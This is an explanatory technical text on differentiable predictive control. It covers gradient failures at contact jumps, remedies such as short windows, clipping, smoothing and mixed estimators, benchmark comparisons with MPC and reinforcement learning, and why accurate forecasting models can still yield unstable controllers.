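A ball thrown just over a wall lands far away, but one thrown slightly lower hits the wall and drops. The landing distance jumps at the height where the ball just clears the wall, but the derivatives on either side don't reflect that jump.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, using a cost that is 0 when $\theta+w$ is negative and 1 otherwise, where $\theta$ is the number to optimise and $w$ is random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average cost at $\theta=0$ rises at a rate of about 0.4. But the derivative in every sampled run is zero, so the average derivative is zero too. Taking more samples does not remove this *bias*, and the variance of the sampled derivatives does not reveal it, because they are all identical.

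Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory but barely reduces it in practice. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that equals $1/\beta$ with a small probability $\beta$ and is otherwise zero. Its true average is 1. If $\beta$ is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 samples contains only zeros about nine times out of ten, so the batch average is 0. They call this error *empirical bias*.

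Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the paper's experiments. In one, a policy with 21 weights moves a paddle to bounce a ball towards a target over 200 steps. Training with derivatives alone stalled, while methods that detected the jumps and switched to sampled costs kept improving. On three standard robot benchmarks, however, the main problem was variance. Bias mattered little there, even after the researchers increased contact stiffness 10-fold for one robot and 50-fold for another.

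Flat regions cause a simpler failure. When Shu and colleagues launched their chain at a wall, 5 of the 60 launch speeds were too low for it to reach the wall. The contact energy and its derivative were both zero for those five speeds. In DPC, a heating valve that passes no water until it is 10% open would block the gradient just as a saturated input does.

Gradients can also lead to a *local minimum*, where every small change raises the cost but some larger change would lower it. A policy that steers left around an obstacle can refine its leftward path, but the gradient contains no information about whether going right would have a lower cost.

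### Short windows closed by a value function

One remedy is to backpropagate through fewer steps. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, introduced a widely used version called SHAC, short for short-horizon actor-critic. For a simulated humanoid, the gradient through all 1,000 steps had a norm above a million. SHAC backpropagates through windows of, for example, 32 steps and estimates the rest. Written with costs instead of rewards, it minimises

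$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\,\ell(x_t,u_t)+\gamma^h\,V(x_h).$$

Here $h$ is the length of the window, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. The *value function* $V$ is a second neural network, trained alongside the policy to predict the total future cost from a given state. It has the same role as the final penalty $p_N$ in DPC. Each window starts where the last one ended, but gradients do not pass between them. On a humanoid driven by simulated muscles, SHAC trained more than 17 times faster than the best established reinforcement-learning method.

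Cutting off the gradient without a good estimate of later rewards makes a policy short-sighted. When Metz and colleagues used short windows without a value function, Ant typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of window lengths.

The value function can also be wrong. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested four window lengths while training a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human movements. With 16-step windows, the value function's estimates diverged and every run failed within minutes. With 32 steps, one run in four collapsed in the same way. Training worked best with 64 steps, and was stable but slower with 128.

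Later methods modify this recipe. AHAC shortens the window around stiff contacts, and SAPO encourages the policy to keep some randomness. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) changes one line of SHAC's code so that no gradient flows through the policy's reaction to its measurements, which deletes the term $K_t^\top g_t$ from the recursion. The modified method performed about as well as SHAC on tasks with low-dimensional states, so that term may contribute little over short windows.

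Short windows also give the errors of a learned model less time to build up.

### Clipping the gradient

Another common remedy, *gradient clipping*, shrinks any gradient above a chosen size. Its success can depend on whether the clipping happens before or after averaging over scenarios. Suppose 999 scenarios each have a gradient of 1 and one has a gradient of minus a billion. The average is about minus a million. Clipping the average to a size of 1 gives −1, which is the wrong direction for 999 of the 1,000 scenarios. Clipping each scenario's gradient to a size of 3 before averaging gives 0.996.

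Metz and colleagues found no clipping setting that made training through 400 steps work. Lu and Chen's results suggest why clipping the whole gradient can fail. SHAC, which clips that way, broke down within four minutes in all three of their runs on a fast simulator of the humanoid. At the breakdown, the largest gradient from a single sample was at least two billion times the median, while 99.9% of the samples looked normal.

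They therefore limited each sample's gradient to three times the batch median. Without this limit, every run collapsed within about 100 updates. With this limit and other changes, their policy took 5.3 minutes to reach a tracking score reported for a leading method based on a learned model after three hours.

Clipping adds bias, and it works only if the extreme gradients contain little useful information, which seems to have been true for the humanoid. In Suh and colleagues' example of a rare large value, the rare samples contain the entire signal, so clipping would remove it.

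### Smoothing with noise

A third approach averages the gradient over slightly different states or inputs. The average cost has no sharp jumps even if the individual costs do, and some samples may lie outside a flat region or a shallow local minimum. The policy then minimises the average cost under noise, which can make it more robust but also more cautious than necessary.

Engineers can instead soften the physics, for example by letting a simulated foot sink slightly into the floor. This improves the gradient but makes the model less accurate. In *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), Aditya, Cheng and colleagues trained a humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance at three levels of contact stiffness, then tested the policies in another simulator. The robot fell in all five runs of every motion when trained with the softest contact, and never fell when trained with the stiffest.

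To train with stiff contact, one method adds noise only where the gradient is unreliable. When the force on a foot exceeds 400 newtons, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot. In each copy it shifts the foot's position, typically by about a centimetre, and its velocity, typically by about two centimetres per second, then runs the copies for two control steps. The rollout continues from their average state, and the gradient passes through all ten copies. Plain SHAC stalled at low reward on the four motions, while this method learned all of them and its policies worked on a real robot. The method needs extra computation and memory, and engineers have to tune the amount of noise.

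### Mixing in sampled costs

The sampled gradients of reinforcement learning are noisy, but neither exploding Jacobians nor jumps spoil them in the same way. Parmas and colleagues combine them with gradients from backpropagation as

$$\hat g=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_0)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1)},$$

where $\hat g_1$ comes from backpropagation and $\hat g_0$ from sampled costs. If backpropagation has a variance of 1 and sampling a variance of 99, the mixture takes 99% of its gradient from backpropagation. Their algorithm chooses the mixture again at every backward step, so it can use derivatives over short stretches even when they are useless over the whole trajectory.

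In one version of the pendulum task with moderate noise, training succeeded in 74% of 100 experiments with backpropagation, 96% with sampled gradients and 99% with the mixture. With very little noise, the success rates were 69%, 57% and 82%. Sampled gradients estimate the effect of a change from random differences between trajectories, so they did worse when the trajectories were almost identical.

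The formula fails at jumps because, if every derivative is zero, the variance of $\hat g_1$ is also zero, and the mixture relies entirely on $\hat g_1$, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues added a safeguard that limits the disagreement between the estimates, but Onoda and colleagues had to set its threshold anywhere from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. Their own test for jumps worked with one setting throughout. For the robot benchmarks, they left this test out and applied the variance formula separately to each time step and each input. This matched or beat the other methods they tried and took roughly as much computation as backpropagation alone.

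### Gradients from learned models

DPC usually differentiates a neural network, which is smoother than a simulator with hard contacts. A network with smooth activation functions and finite weights has bounded one-step derivatives. Lu and Chen compared a learned model's gradients with the simulator's along the same trajectories. The gradients mostly agreed, with a median cosine of about 0.9. But where the simulator's gradients were most extreme, the learned model's were less than half as large and sometimes pointed the opposite way.

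Gradients can grow over many steps even when the model is smooth. As the window became longer, the largest gradients grew at a similar rate in the learned model and the simulator, and the chaos in *PIPPS* arose in a smooth learned model.

The Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents has moved away from backpropagation through the model. These agents learn their behaviour entirely from trajectories generated by a learned model (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). The first Dreamer (2020) trained its policy much as DPC does, by backpropagating through 15 predicted steps with a value function at the end. DreamerV2 (2021) kept backpropagation for continuous control but used sampled gradients for Atari games, choosing the method that worked better for each. Atari actions are discrete, so backpropagation has to use approximate derivatives, as it does for the whole number of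 heating rods. The version of DreamerV3 published in 2025 uses sampled gradients for both continuous and discrete actions.

Other researchers still backpropagate through learned models. SuperMimic, the method whose three-hour score Lu and Chen matched, does so to control a humanoid.

### Which plants suit DPC

The easiest plants for DPC respond smoothly to their inputs and settle after a disturbance, so the Jacobian products do not grow. It also helps if the consequences of an input appear within a short horizon and the cost changes at every step, as it does when the controller follows a target. Heated rooms and electric motors fit this description well because heat leaks out of the room and electrical resistance damps the motor's currents. The motor policy described earlier also has a horizon of only five steps.

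Gradient training is harder with on/off equipment, valves with dead zones, sticking friction and robots that touch things. It is also harder with plants that are unstable without control, at least until the policy has learned to stabilise them. The humanoid results show that gradients can work even on such systems, but only with remedies that basic DPC lacks.

Engineers can check for misleading gradients during training by recording each scenario's gradient as well as the average. They can also change the policy's weights slightly in a few random directions, recompute the predicted cost over many scenarios, and compare the changes in cost with those the gradient predicts. If the two agree and the predicted cost is low, but the controller still performs badly on the plant, model error is the likely cause.

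## How does it perform against other controllers and on real equipment?

With an accurate model, DPC usually controls about as well as MPC and needs much less computation while it runs. The strength of this evidence depends on where the researchers ran the trained policy. If they ran it in the same model used for training, the experiment could not show the effects of model error. A separate simulator can reveal them, but only if it differs noticeably from the model. Real equipment is the hardest test because it adds noisy sensors, delays and parts that change with temperature and wear.

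### On real equipment

Drgoňa and colleagues ran their fan-and-float policy on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, connected to a laboratory device called FlexyAir. They released the results as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. In the first test, the target height moved from 20 cm to 15 cm and then to 28 cm, with limits at 13 and 30 cm. DPC had a mean squared tracking error of 1.76, compared with 8.97 for explicit MPC, and its absolute errors added up to 265, compared with 526. Both controllers stayed within the limits.

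Much of this advantage probably arose because DPC received the targets in advance and explicit MPC did not. Once the float was moving, both controllers moved it at about the same rate. Explicit MPC also had a prediction horizon of only five steps and used a simplified linear model, while DPC used a nonlinear neural one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DPC would beat an MPC controller with the same model and information.

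In the second test, the target and both limits rose and fell in waves, and the target sometimes lay outside the limits. The float stayed within the limits despite the noisy sensor, although the squared penalty used in training would have allowed a small violation. The researchers did not run explicit MPC in this test.

DPC's clearest gains over explicit MPC were in memory and preparation time. With a ten-step horizon, the DPC policy took about six minutes to train and occupied 17 kilobytes, while explicit MPC took three days to prepare and occupied 65 megabytes. With a 15-step horizon, which explicit MPC could not handle, the DPC policy took about twelve minutes to train and occupied 21 kilobytes. DPC was hardly faster to run. With a five-step horizon, both controllers took less than half a millisecond on average, and the slowest evaluation took 7 milliseconds for DPC and 1.3 for explicit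 MPC. Both of these maximum times are short compared with the quarter of a second between fan commands.

The motor-drive study of November 2026, *Towards Industrial Application*, makes a more even comparison. Engineers from Aalborg University and the manufacturer Danfoss tested a policy with 92 weights on a 3-kilowatt motor and a commercial frequency converter. Every 100 microseconds, the controller sets two voltages to make the motor's currents follow their targets. The MPC controller used the same physical equations, objective function and five-step horizon as the policy. An ordinary solver was too slow for the drive's processor, so the engineers derived the MPC solution algebraically beforehand. This solution minimizes the tracking objective but ignores the limits on current and voltage.

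The engineers changed the current target from 0 to 5 amperes and from 5 to 1, at half the rated speed and at full speed. Both controllers settled in 1.3 to 1.6 milliseconds, and their times never differed by more than 0.1 milliseconds. When the engineers suddenly loaded the motor with about half its rated torque, DPC recovered in 0.41 seconds and MPC in 0.40. This test is weaker evidence about the current controllers, because recovery took hundreds of times longer than a change of current and probably depended mainly on the slower speed controller, which both versions shared.

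The engineers then tested the effect of model error by raising the inductance by 20% in the equations behind both controllers while leaving the motor unchanged. At full speed, DPC's transient lengthened from about 1.3 to 1.7 milliseconds and the currents deviated further before settling, but the loop stayed stable. They report "a comparable degradation" for MPC but give no duration.

A simplified calculation shows why an error of this size is tolerable. Inductance determines how quickly a voltage changes the current, so overstating it by 20% makes the model's input sensitivity a sixth too small, and the policy applies too much voltage. If the policy tried to remove a current error in a single step, it would overshoot by 20% of the error, then by 4% in the other direction, and soon settle. In the earlier heating example, the real room responded twice as strongly as the model predicted, and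 the temperature never settled. The motor test covered only one size and direction of error, in a physics-based model. A learned model's errors could also vary with speed and current.

### On separate simulators

*SD-DPC*, from October 2026, compares policies on three simulated plants. The first task is to make the water levels in two connected tanks follow changing targets. The second is to bring a Van der Pol oscillator, which would otherwise keep swinging, to rest. The third is the problem described earlier of moving a point around an obstacle. The researchers trained each policy on a model fitted to data, then ran it on the plant's true equations in 500 new scenarios.

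The comparison covers four controllers. IPOPT, a general-purpose optimisation program, used the exact equations and optimised each scenario separately. The neural policy and the short formula were both trained with DPC. The fourth controller used the same formula, but with coefficients fitted to imitate the neural policy. The table gives the mean squared error near the end of each task, in thousandths. Smaller is better.

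| Controller | Two tanks | Oscillator | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT with exact equations | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural policy trained by DPC | 0.144 | 41.0 | 0.298 |
| Short formula trained by DPC | 0.012 | 49.9 | 4.75 |
| Short formula imitating the neural policy | 0.209 | 96.8 | 62.6 |

On the tanks, a six-term formula had one-twelfth the error of the neural policy. Both policies were trained on the same model, so the difference came from the form of the policy or its training. But on the obstacle task, the formula's error was 16 times the neural policy's. All the controllers stayed within the limits on the tanks and the oscillator.

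The formula for the oscillator has only three terms, which makes it possible to check its stability by hand. With $x_1$ for position and $x_2$ for velocity, the plant and the policy are

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=(1-x_1^2)x_2-x_1+u,$$

$$u=-0.987x_1-2.886x_2+0.272x_1^2x_2.$$

Consider the quantity $V=\tfrac12(1.987x_1^2+x_2^2)$, which resembles an energy and is zero only at rest. Differentiating it and substituting the equations gives

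$$\dot V=-1.886x_2^2-0.728x_1^2x_2^2.$$

This is never positive, so $V$ cannot grow. It is zero when the velocity is zero, but the oscillator can stay at zero velocity only at the origin, so it eventually comes to rest there. This argument applies when the input acts continuously and never reaches its limits.

These results show what DPC can do with a nearly perfect model. *Learning to Control PDEs with Differentiable Predictive Control and Time-Integrated Neural Operators* (Roy Sarkar, Drgoňa and Goswami, 2025) uses less accurate models. A partial differential equation (PDE) describes a quantity that varies in space as well as time, such as the temperature along a rod. The state is then a whole curve, which the paper represents by its values at about 100 points. A neural network predicts how fast each value is changing, and a standard numerical method uses those rates to compute the next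 curve.

Policies were trained for three PDEs and run on a separate numerical solver. In the heat equation, the policy had to produce a target temperature profile. In the Fisher-KPP equation, it had to shape the density of a population that grows and spreads. In Burgers' equation, it had to keep a wave smooth that would otherwise steepen into a sudden jump, or shock. On new trajectories, the learned models' average errors were 1.6% for heat, 1.2% for Fisher-KPP and 9.2% for Burgers.

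On the population task, DPC's mean squared error was slightly lower than nonlinear MPC's (0.0014 against 0.0018). On the heat task it was higher (0.0077 against 0.0042), although the results varied widely between scenarios. On Burgers' equation, DPC's average cost was 14 times that of MPC, even though the policy cut the wave's curvature by 74% compared with no control.

The largest gap in control therefore occurred with the least accurate model, but model error may not be the only cause. MPC used a discretised form of the true equations, so it had better information in all three tasks. Shocks can also make gradients unreliable, as jumps do in other plants. Roy Sarkar and colleagues did not separate these causes and left robustness to model error for future work.

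Model error had a more serious effect in a six-room house. In *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings*, Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to set the temperature of the water from a central boiler and its flow to six radiators. They fitted a neural model to 90 days of data, sampled every 15 minutes, from a detailed simulator of a Belgian house. Training the policy over an eight-hour horizon took less than 100 seconds on an ordinary computer.

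In the learned model, the policy kept the rooms within their temperature limits and used close to the minimum energy. On the detailed simulator, it could not compensate for the model's errors. Drgoňa and colleagues give no figures for the simulator test, but they name plant-model mismatch as a main limitation and conclude that DPC's performance in a real building depends on identifying the building's dynamics accurately.

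The model also received only one of the simulator's 41 outside influences, the outdoor temperature, so it could not predict how sunshine would warm the rooms. The study does not test how much of the failure came from the missing inputs. Xu and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with a separate building simulator and a method that allows for prediction errors.

### With the same model, against MPC and reinforcement learning

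In their work on linear systems, Drgoňa and colleagues compared DPC with three kinds of MPC and three reinforcement-learning methods. Each controller had to make the temperature of a simulated building with one heat source follow a daily wave between 18 and 22 degrees. The researchers designed all the controllers with the correct average equations, then tested them with and without random disturbances, some added to the state and others multiplying the coefficients of the dynamics.

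Without disturbances, DPC and all three MPC controllers stayed within the temperature limits. With both kinds of disturbance, DPC still had no violations, while the average violation was 1.106 for standard MPC and 0.066 for robust MPC, which plans for disturbances. But DPC used 1,139 units of energy, compared with 866 for standard MPC and 836 for robust MPC, even though all these controllers had the same objective weights. Drgoňa and colleagues attribute the difference to DPC's training on the average objective over many situations, which favoured comfort and limits over energy.

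This result tells us little about how DPC performs when its model is always wrong in the same direction. The disturbances changed at random from step to step, so they partly cancelled out over time, whereas an error like the motor's wrong inductance never does. In a second experiment on the same building, DPC was not given the equations. It learned a linear model from one week of data and kept updating both the model and the policy while it ran. With both disturbances, its average violation was 0.053, close to that of robust MPC with the correct equations. This is encouraging, but the building was itself linear, so a linear model could fit it well.

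The three reinforcement learning methods did much worse. Even without disturbances, their mean squared tracking errors ranged from 9.6 to 17.0, compared with 1.4 for MPC, and all three broke the temperature limits. But the researchers trained them for 30,000 episodes, with the same number of gradient updates as DPC, and acknowledge that these methods typically need many more samples and might improve with them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that DPC learns from fewer samples, but does not show that its final policy would still be better if the other methods had more training.

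Collecting more samples can take a long time. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of fluid simulations for testing controllers, including DPC. In its two-dimensional simulation of air flowing over a wing, one control step takes about 29 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so running 100,000 steps one after another would take about a month. The simulator is differentiable, so DPC can train through it directly. Where enough samples are available, reinforcement learning can control difficult plants, such as the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

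*Towards Industrial Application* tested how well DPC's penalties keep the motor within limits of 325 volts and 10 amperes. The policy broke no limit at 10,000 operating points within its training range. At 3,000 further points, with the speed range extended by 20%, it broke a limit at about 0.07% of them, or roughly two. The average difference between its voltages and those of MPC also rose from about 4% of the voltage limit to 7.5%.

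This check ran offline on predicted currents, not on the drive, so it cannot reveal violations caused by model error. MPC has the same weakness because it enforces limits on its own predictions, which is how standard MPC could break the building's temperature limits under disturbances.

### Data, training and computing time

DPC and MPC need the same measurements if they use the same learned model. Once the model is learned, MPC can run, while DPC must first train a policy, which requires no new measurements. Reinforcement learning can train without a learned model, but it then has to gather experience on the plant or a simulator. If it trains inside a learned model instead, it needs about as many measurements as DPC and faces the same model errors.

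Training a policy took minutes or less in the float and house experiments. But if the engineer changes the objective or corrects the model, MPC can use the new version at the next step, while DPC has to retrain the policy. DPC can adapt immediately only to changes that the policy receives as inputs, such as new targets.

Training a policy to imitate MPC took longer than training one with DPC in a test on a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft. Drgoňa and colleagues trained a DPC policy on 5,000 starting states in 631 seconds. The imitation policy took 1,928 seconds, including 130 to compute the MPC solutions it learned from. They caution that this ratio may not hold for other problems. The two policies were almost equally likely to stabilise the aircraft within its limits, whereas success rates differed more in the obstacle test, where there was almost no room for error.

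How much computing time DPC saves depends on the controller it replaces. The table gives average times per control step. The quadcopter is another linear example from Drgoňa and colleagues, with twelve states and four inputs.

| Plant | Alternative to DPC | DPC (ms) | Alternative (ms) | Where the DPC policy ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and float, five steps | Explicit MPC | 0.37 | 0.46 | Real device |
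| Electric motor | MPC solved algebraically beforehand | 0.0035 | about 0.017 | Real device |
| Quadcopter | Online MPC | 0.20 | 8.7 | Its training model |
| Two tanks | Online MPC with exact equations | 0.017 | 8.4 | Separate simulator |
| Heat equation | Online MPC with discretised true equations | 0.25 | 4,300 | Separate simulator |

DPC saves little computation time when engineers can solve MPC in advance, but a great deal when MPC would have to solve a difficult problem at every step. On the motor, both controllers finish well within the 100 microseconds available, so DPC mainly frees the processor for other work. For the heat equation, MPC takes more than four seconds to choose each input, which would be too slow for any plant that needs faster decisions.

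The slowest step can matter more than the average, because a controller has to finish computing each input before it is due. On the quadcopter, the MPC solver took up to 96 milliseconds and DPC took at most 1 millisecond. A neural policy performs the same calculation every time, so its computing time is easier to predict than that of a solver, which may need more iterations in some situations.

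## Why can a model that forecasts well control badly?

Engineers usually test a learned model on recordings held out from training, by giving it the recorded inputs and comparing its open-loop forecast with the recorded states. This measures average error under those inputs, but a trained policy chooses new inputs in response to the state. A model can therefore pass the test and still produce a policy that makes the plant unstable.

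The calculations below use the heated room again. Let $x$ be its temperature minus the target, in degrees, and $u$ the heating power above or below the usual level, in kilowatts. The policy is $u=-kx$. If the objective includes only temperature errors, the best gain $k$ brings the predicted error to zero in one step. DPC and MPC would both give that gain, so the failures don't depend on the choice of optimiser.

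### Inputs too small to reveal their effect

Suppose that the real room and the learned model are

$$\text{plant: } x'=x+1.1u,\qquad \text{model: } x'=x+0.5u,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The model has less than half of the heater's true effect. In the recordings, the temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the inputs vary independently of it with a standard deviation of only 0.05 kilowatts. The model's error is $0.6u$, which has a standard deviation of 0.03 degrees. The variance of this error is 0.0009, compared with about 1.003 for the next temperature, so the model explains 99.9% of the variance. Even a 32-step forecast under the recorded inputs explains 97%.

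The best gain in the model is $k=2$, because $x-0.5\times2x=0$. On the plant, the same policy gives

$$x'=x-1.1\times 2x=-1.2x.$$

A room that is one degree too cold becomes 1.2 degrees too warm, then 1.44 degrees too cold. Without limits on the heater, the error would pass 38 degrees after 20 steps.

The forecast score was high mainly because the temperature hardly changes in one step. Predicting that the next temperature will equal the present one explains 99.7% of the variance. The model's score falls to 70% when measured on the *change* in temperature. The new policy also uses much larger inputs than the recordings contain. For a one-degree temperature error it outputs 2 kilowatts, 40 times the standard deviation of the recorded inputs, and the model's prediction error grows in proportion to the input.

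Ordinary training can produce this model. Engineers often add a penalty on large coefficients, known as weight decay, to keep a model from fitting noise. With 100 noise-free recordings that have the statistics above, minimising the sum of squared errors plus 0.3 times the sum of the squared coefficients shrinks the coefficient of $x$ from 1 to 0.997 and the coefficient of $u$ from 1.1 to 0.5. The recorded inputs are so small that getting their effect wrong adds very little to the squared error.

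Noise has a similar effect. If random disturbances of 0.3 degrees affect each of the 100 recordings, a least-squares fit without a penalty has a standard error of 0.03 for the coefficient of $x$ and 0.6 for the coefficient of $u$. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005), a review of research on modelling for controller design, reports that for linear systems the variance of the estimated response is roughly proportional to the noise power divided by the product of the input power and the number of measurements. Doubling the size of the inputs therefore reduces the variance about as much as recording for four times as long.

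Penalizing the input can limit the harm from model error. With the $0.1u^2$ penalty from the earlier worked example and a long horizon, the optimal gain for the model drops to about 1.53. The plant's temperature error then changes by a factor of −0.68 at each step, so the temperature overshoots but settles.

### Data recorded under feedback

Most plants are already running under some controller when engineers record them. Suppose the old controller of the same room was $u=-0.5x$. Every recording then satisfies $x'=x-0.55x=0.45x$. Now consider the model

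$$x'=0.55x+0.2u.$$

Suppose the plant is $x_{t+1}=x_t+1.1u_t$ and the learned model is $x_{t+1}=0.55x_t+0.2u_t$. With $u=-0.5x$, both give $x_{t+1}=0.45x_t$, so the model's forecasts under that policy are perfect over any number of steps. The best gain for the model is $k=0.55/0.2=2.75$, which brings its state to zero in one step. On the plant, the same gain multiplies the error by $1-1.1\times2.75\approx-2.03$, so each deviation roughly doubles and changes sign at every step.

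This error is harder to notice than that of the earlier model that ignored its input, because in this model the heater does warm the room, only too weakly. Every model $x'=ax+bu$ with $a-0.5b=0.45$ fits the recordings equally well, but any positive $b$ below about 0.34 leads to a policy that destabilises the plant. More recordings would not help, because they would all satisfy $u=-0.5x$ too.

The engineer has to add variation to the input that does not depend on the state. If the old controller applies $u=-0.5x+r$, where $r$ is a random test signal, the model's prediction differs from the plant's response by $0.9r$, so only the test signal exposes the error. Gevers' formula for data recorded under feedback likewise includes only the part of the input power that comes from changes in the target.

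### States that the data lack

A model can also be exactly right across its training data but wrong in states the new policy reaches. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the old thermostat kept a room between 19 and 21 degrees. In that range, the unheated room loses a tenth of its temperature every hour, and the model learned this rate perfectly. A policy trained to save money now warms the room to 24 degrees before two expensive hours and switches the heating off. The model predicts 21.6 degrees after one hour and 19.4 after two, both above the limit of 18, but it has no data above 21 degrees, where the learned rate may not hold.

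But the house has a ventilation system that switches on above 22 degrees and doubles the loss. The room falls to 19.2 degrees in the first hour and 17.3 in the second. No test on the old recordings could have revealed this, because the ventilation never ran in them.

The data must also cover combinations of temperature and heating input. The recordings may include cold rooms and strong heating, but never strong heating in a cold room. In the previous example, the old controller applied only one input at each temperature, so the recordings lacked every other combination.

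The copied policy in the earlier obstacle test failed similarly, because it reached states that were missing from its training data. An optimiser can worsen this problem by favouring states where the model's errors lower the predicted cost.

### Errors that accumulate

The remaining mechanism is the accumulation of small errors. Even if the model is only slightly wrong at every step, the predicted and actual trajectories drift apart, and the policy affects how fast.

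*SD-DPC* derives a bound on the drift. Let $x_t$ be the state that the model $F$ predicts and $z_t$ the state of the plant $G$. Both start from the same point and use the same policy $\pi$. Assume that the model's one-step error is never larger than $\delta$. The distance between the two trajectories, $d_t=\|x_t-z_t\|$, then satisfies

$$d_{t+1}\le \underbrace{\|F(x_t,\pi(x_t))-F(z_t,\pi(z_t))\|}_{\text{old difference, carried forward}}+\underbrace{\|F(z_t,\pi(z_t))-G(z_t,\pi(z_t))\|}_{\text{new error, at most }\delta}.$$

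To bound the first part, let $L_x$ be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a difference in the state, $L_u$ the same for a difference in the input, and $L_\pi$ the largest factor by which the policy turns a difference in the state into one in the input. The old difference reaches the next state directly and through the policy's reaction, so

$$d_{t+1}\le a\,d_t+\delta,\qquad a=L_x+L_uL_\pi.$$

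Starting from $d_0=0$, this gives $d_1\le\delta$, then $d_2\le\delta(1+a)$, and in general

$$d_t\le\delta\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{t-1}).$$

The table shows the bound for an error of $\delta=0.01$ per step.

| $a$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | never above 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | grows exponentially |

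A policy that reacts strongly to the state has a larger $L_\pi$, which makes $a$ larger. The same model error can therefore be harmless under one policy and serious under another.

The bound is usually too pessimistic as a numerical guarantee, because it adds the two effects of a difference even when they cancel. With the model $x'=x+0.5u$ and the gain $k=0.5$, it uses $a=1+0.25=1.25$ and allows a drift of about 2,800 after 50 steps. The feedback actually multiplies differences by $1-0.25=0.75$, so the drift can never exceed 0.04. *SD-DPC* acknowledges that $a$ is typically above 1. The constants for its obstacle task give $a\approx1.32$, so even an error of a millionth per step would allow a drift of more than three million over the 100 steps. In the tests, the policy almost always avoided the obstacle.

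A more accurate estimate uses the factor by which the model and policy together multiply a difference in state at each step. This factor also shows why the accuracy of a long forecast is a poor guide to control. Suppose a plant follows $x'=1.1x+u$ and its model has an error of 0.01 per step. A 50-step open-loop forecast could be wrong by 11.6. Under the policy $u=-0.6x$, the factor falls from 1.1 to 0.5, and the prediction stays within 0.02 of the true state.

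Both versions assume that $\delta$ holds at every state that either trajectory visits, which rules out the previous mechanism. They also require $\delta$ to be small for the inputs that the new policy applies. In the first room example, the policy with $k=2$ produces a one-step error of 1.2 degrees for every degree of deviation, so the error grows with the deviation.

### Three systems under feedback

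Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* compares three systems to show how open-loop behaviour misleads. Each has an input $u$ and an output $y$. The formula in the second column is the *transfer function*, a compact way of writing a linear differential equation in which $s$ stands for taking the rate of change.

| System | Transfer function | Constant input of 1 | Feedback $u=r-y$, target $r=1$ |
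|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | $\dfrac{100}{s+1}$ | Settles at 100 | Settles at 0.990 |
| $P_2$ | $\dfrac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$ | Settles at 100 | Oscillates with growing swings |
| $P_3$ | $\dfrac{100}{s-1}$ | Grows without limit | Settles at 1.010 |

The first two systems look almost the same in open loop. $P_2$ is $P_1$ with two lags of 0.025 seconds each added at the input, and their responses to a constant input never differ by more than 5% of the final value. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial for control software, simulates noisy measurements of $P_1$ and notes that it would be very hard to tell which system fits them better. Under feedback, $P_1$ settles within a few hundredths of a second, while $P_2$ oscillates about seven times a second, with swings that double in size roughly every half second.

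$P_1$ and $P_3$ are the opposite case. Left alone, one settles and the other runs away. Written as differential equations with the feedback included, they become

$$P_1:\ \dot y=-101y+100r,\qquad P_3:\ \dot y=-99y+100r.$$

The feedback adds $-100y$ to both $P_1$ and $P_3$, so the difference between $-y$ and $+y$ hardly matters. A forecaster would immediately reject $P_3$ as a model of $P_1$, but $P_3$ would work very well for designing this controller.

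The lags in $P_2$ delay each correction, so the output has already moved by the time the correction takes effect, and it gets pushed too far. The effect depends on the strength of the feedback. With $u=K(r-y)$, the loop around $P_2$ is stable for gains $K$ up to about 0.84, and JuliaControl reports a reasonably well-damped response at 0.2. $P_1$ is therefore a good model of $P_2$ if the controller is gentle, but relying on it is dangerous if the controller is aggressive. A policy trained only on $P_1$ would tend to become aggressive, because in $P_1$ raising the gain always makes the response faster and more accurate.

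Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) uses the same example to argue that engineers cannot judge from open-loop responses how variations in a plant will affect a feedback loop, and that they need a measure of difference that takes the feedback into account.

### The gap metric

The *gap metric* and the *ν-gap* (nu-gap), a refinement of it by the control theorist Vinnicombe, measure how differently two systems behave under the same feedback. The ν-gap lies between 0 and 1, and a small value means that the two systems behave similarly.

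It compares the systems one frequency at a time. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, the output becomes a sine wave of the same frequency with a different size and timing. A complex number $P(\omega)$ records both. For two systems, the distance at that frequency is

$$\kappa(\omega)=\frac{|P_1(\omega)-P_2(\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(\omega)|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2(\omega)|^2}},$$

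and the ν-gap is the largest value over all frequencies. Two systems that fail an additional test, which concerns their unstable behaviour, have a ν-gap of 1.

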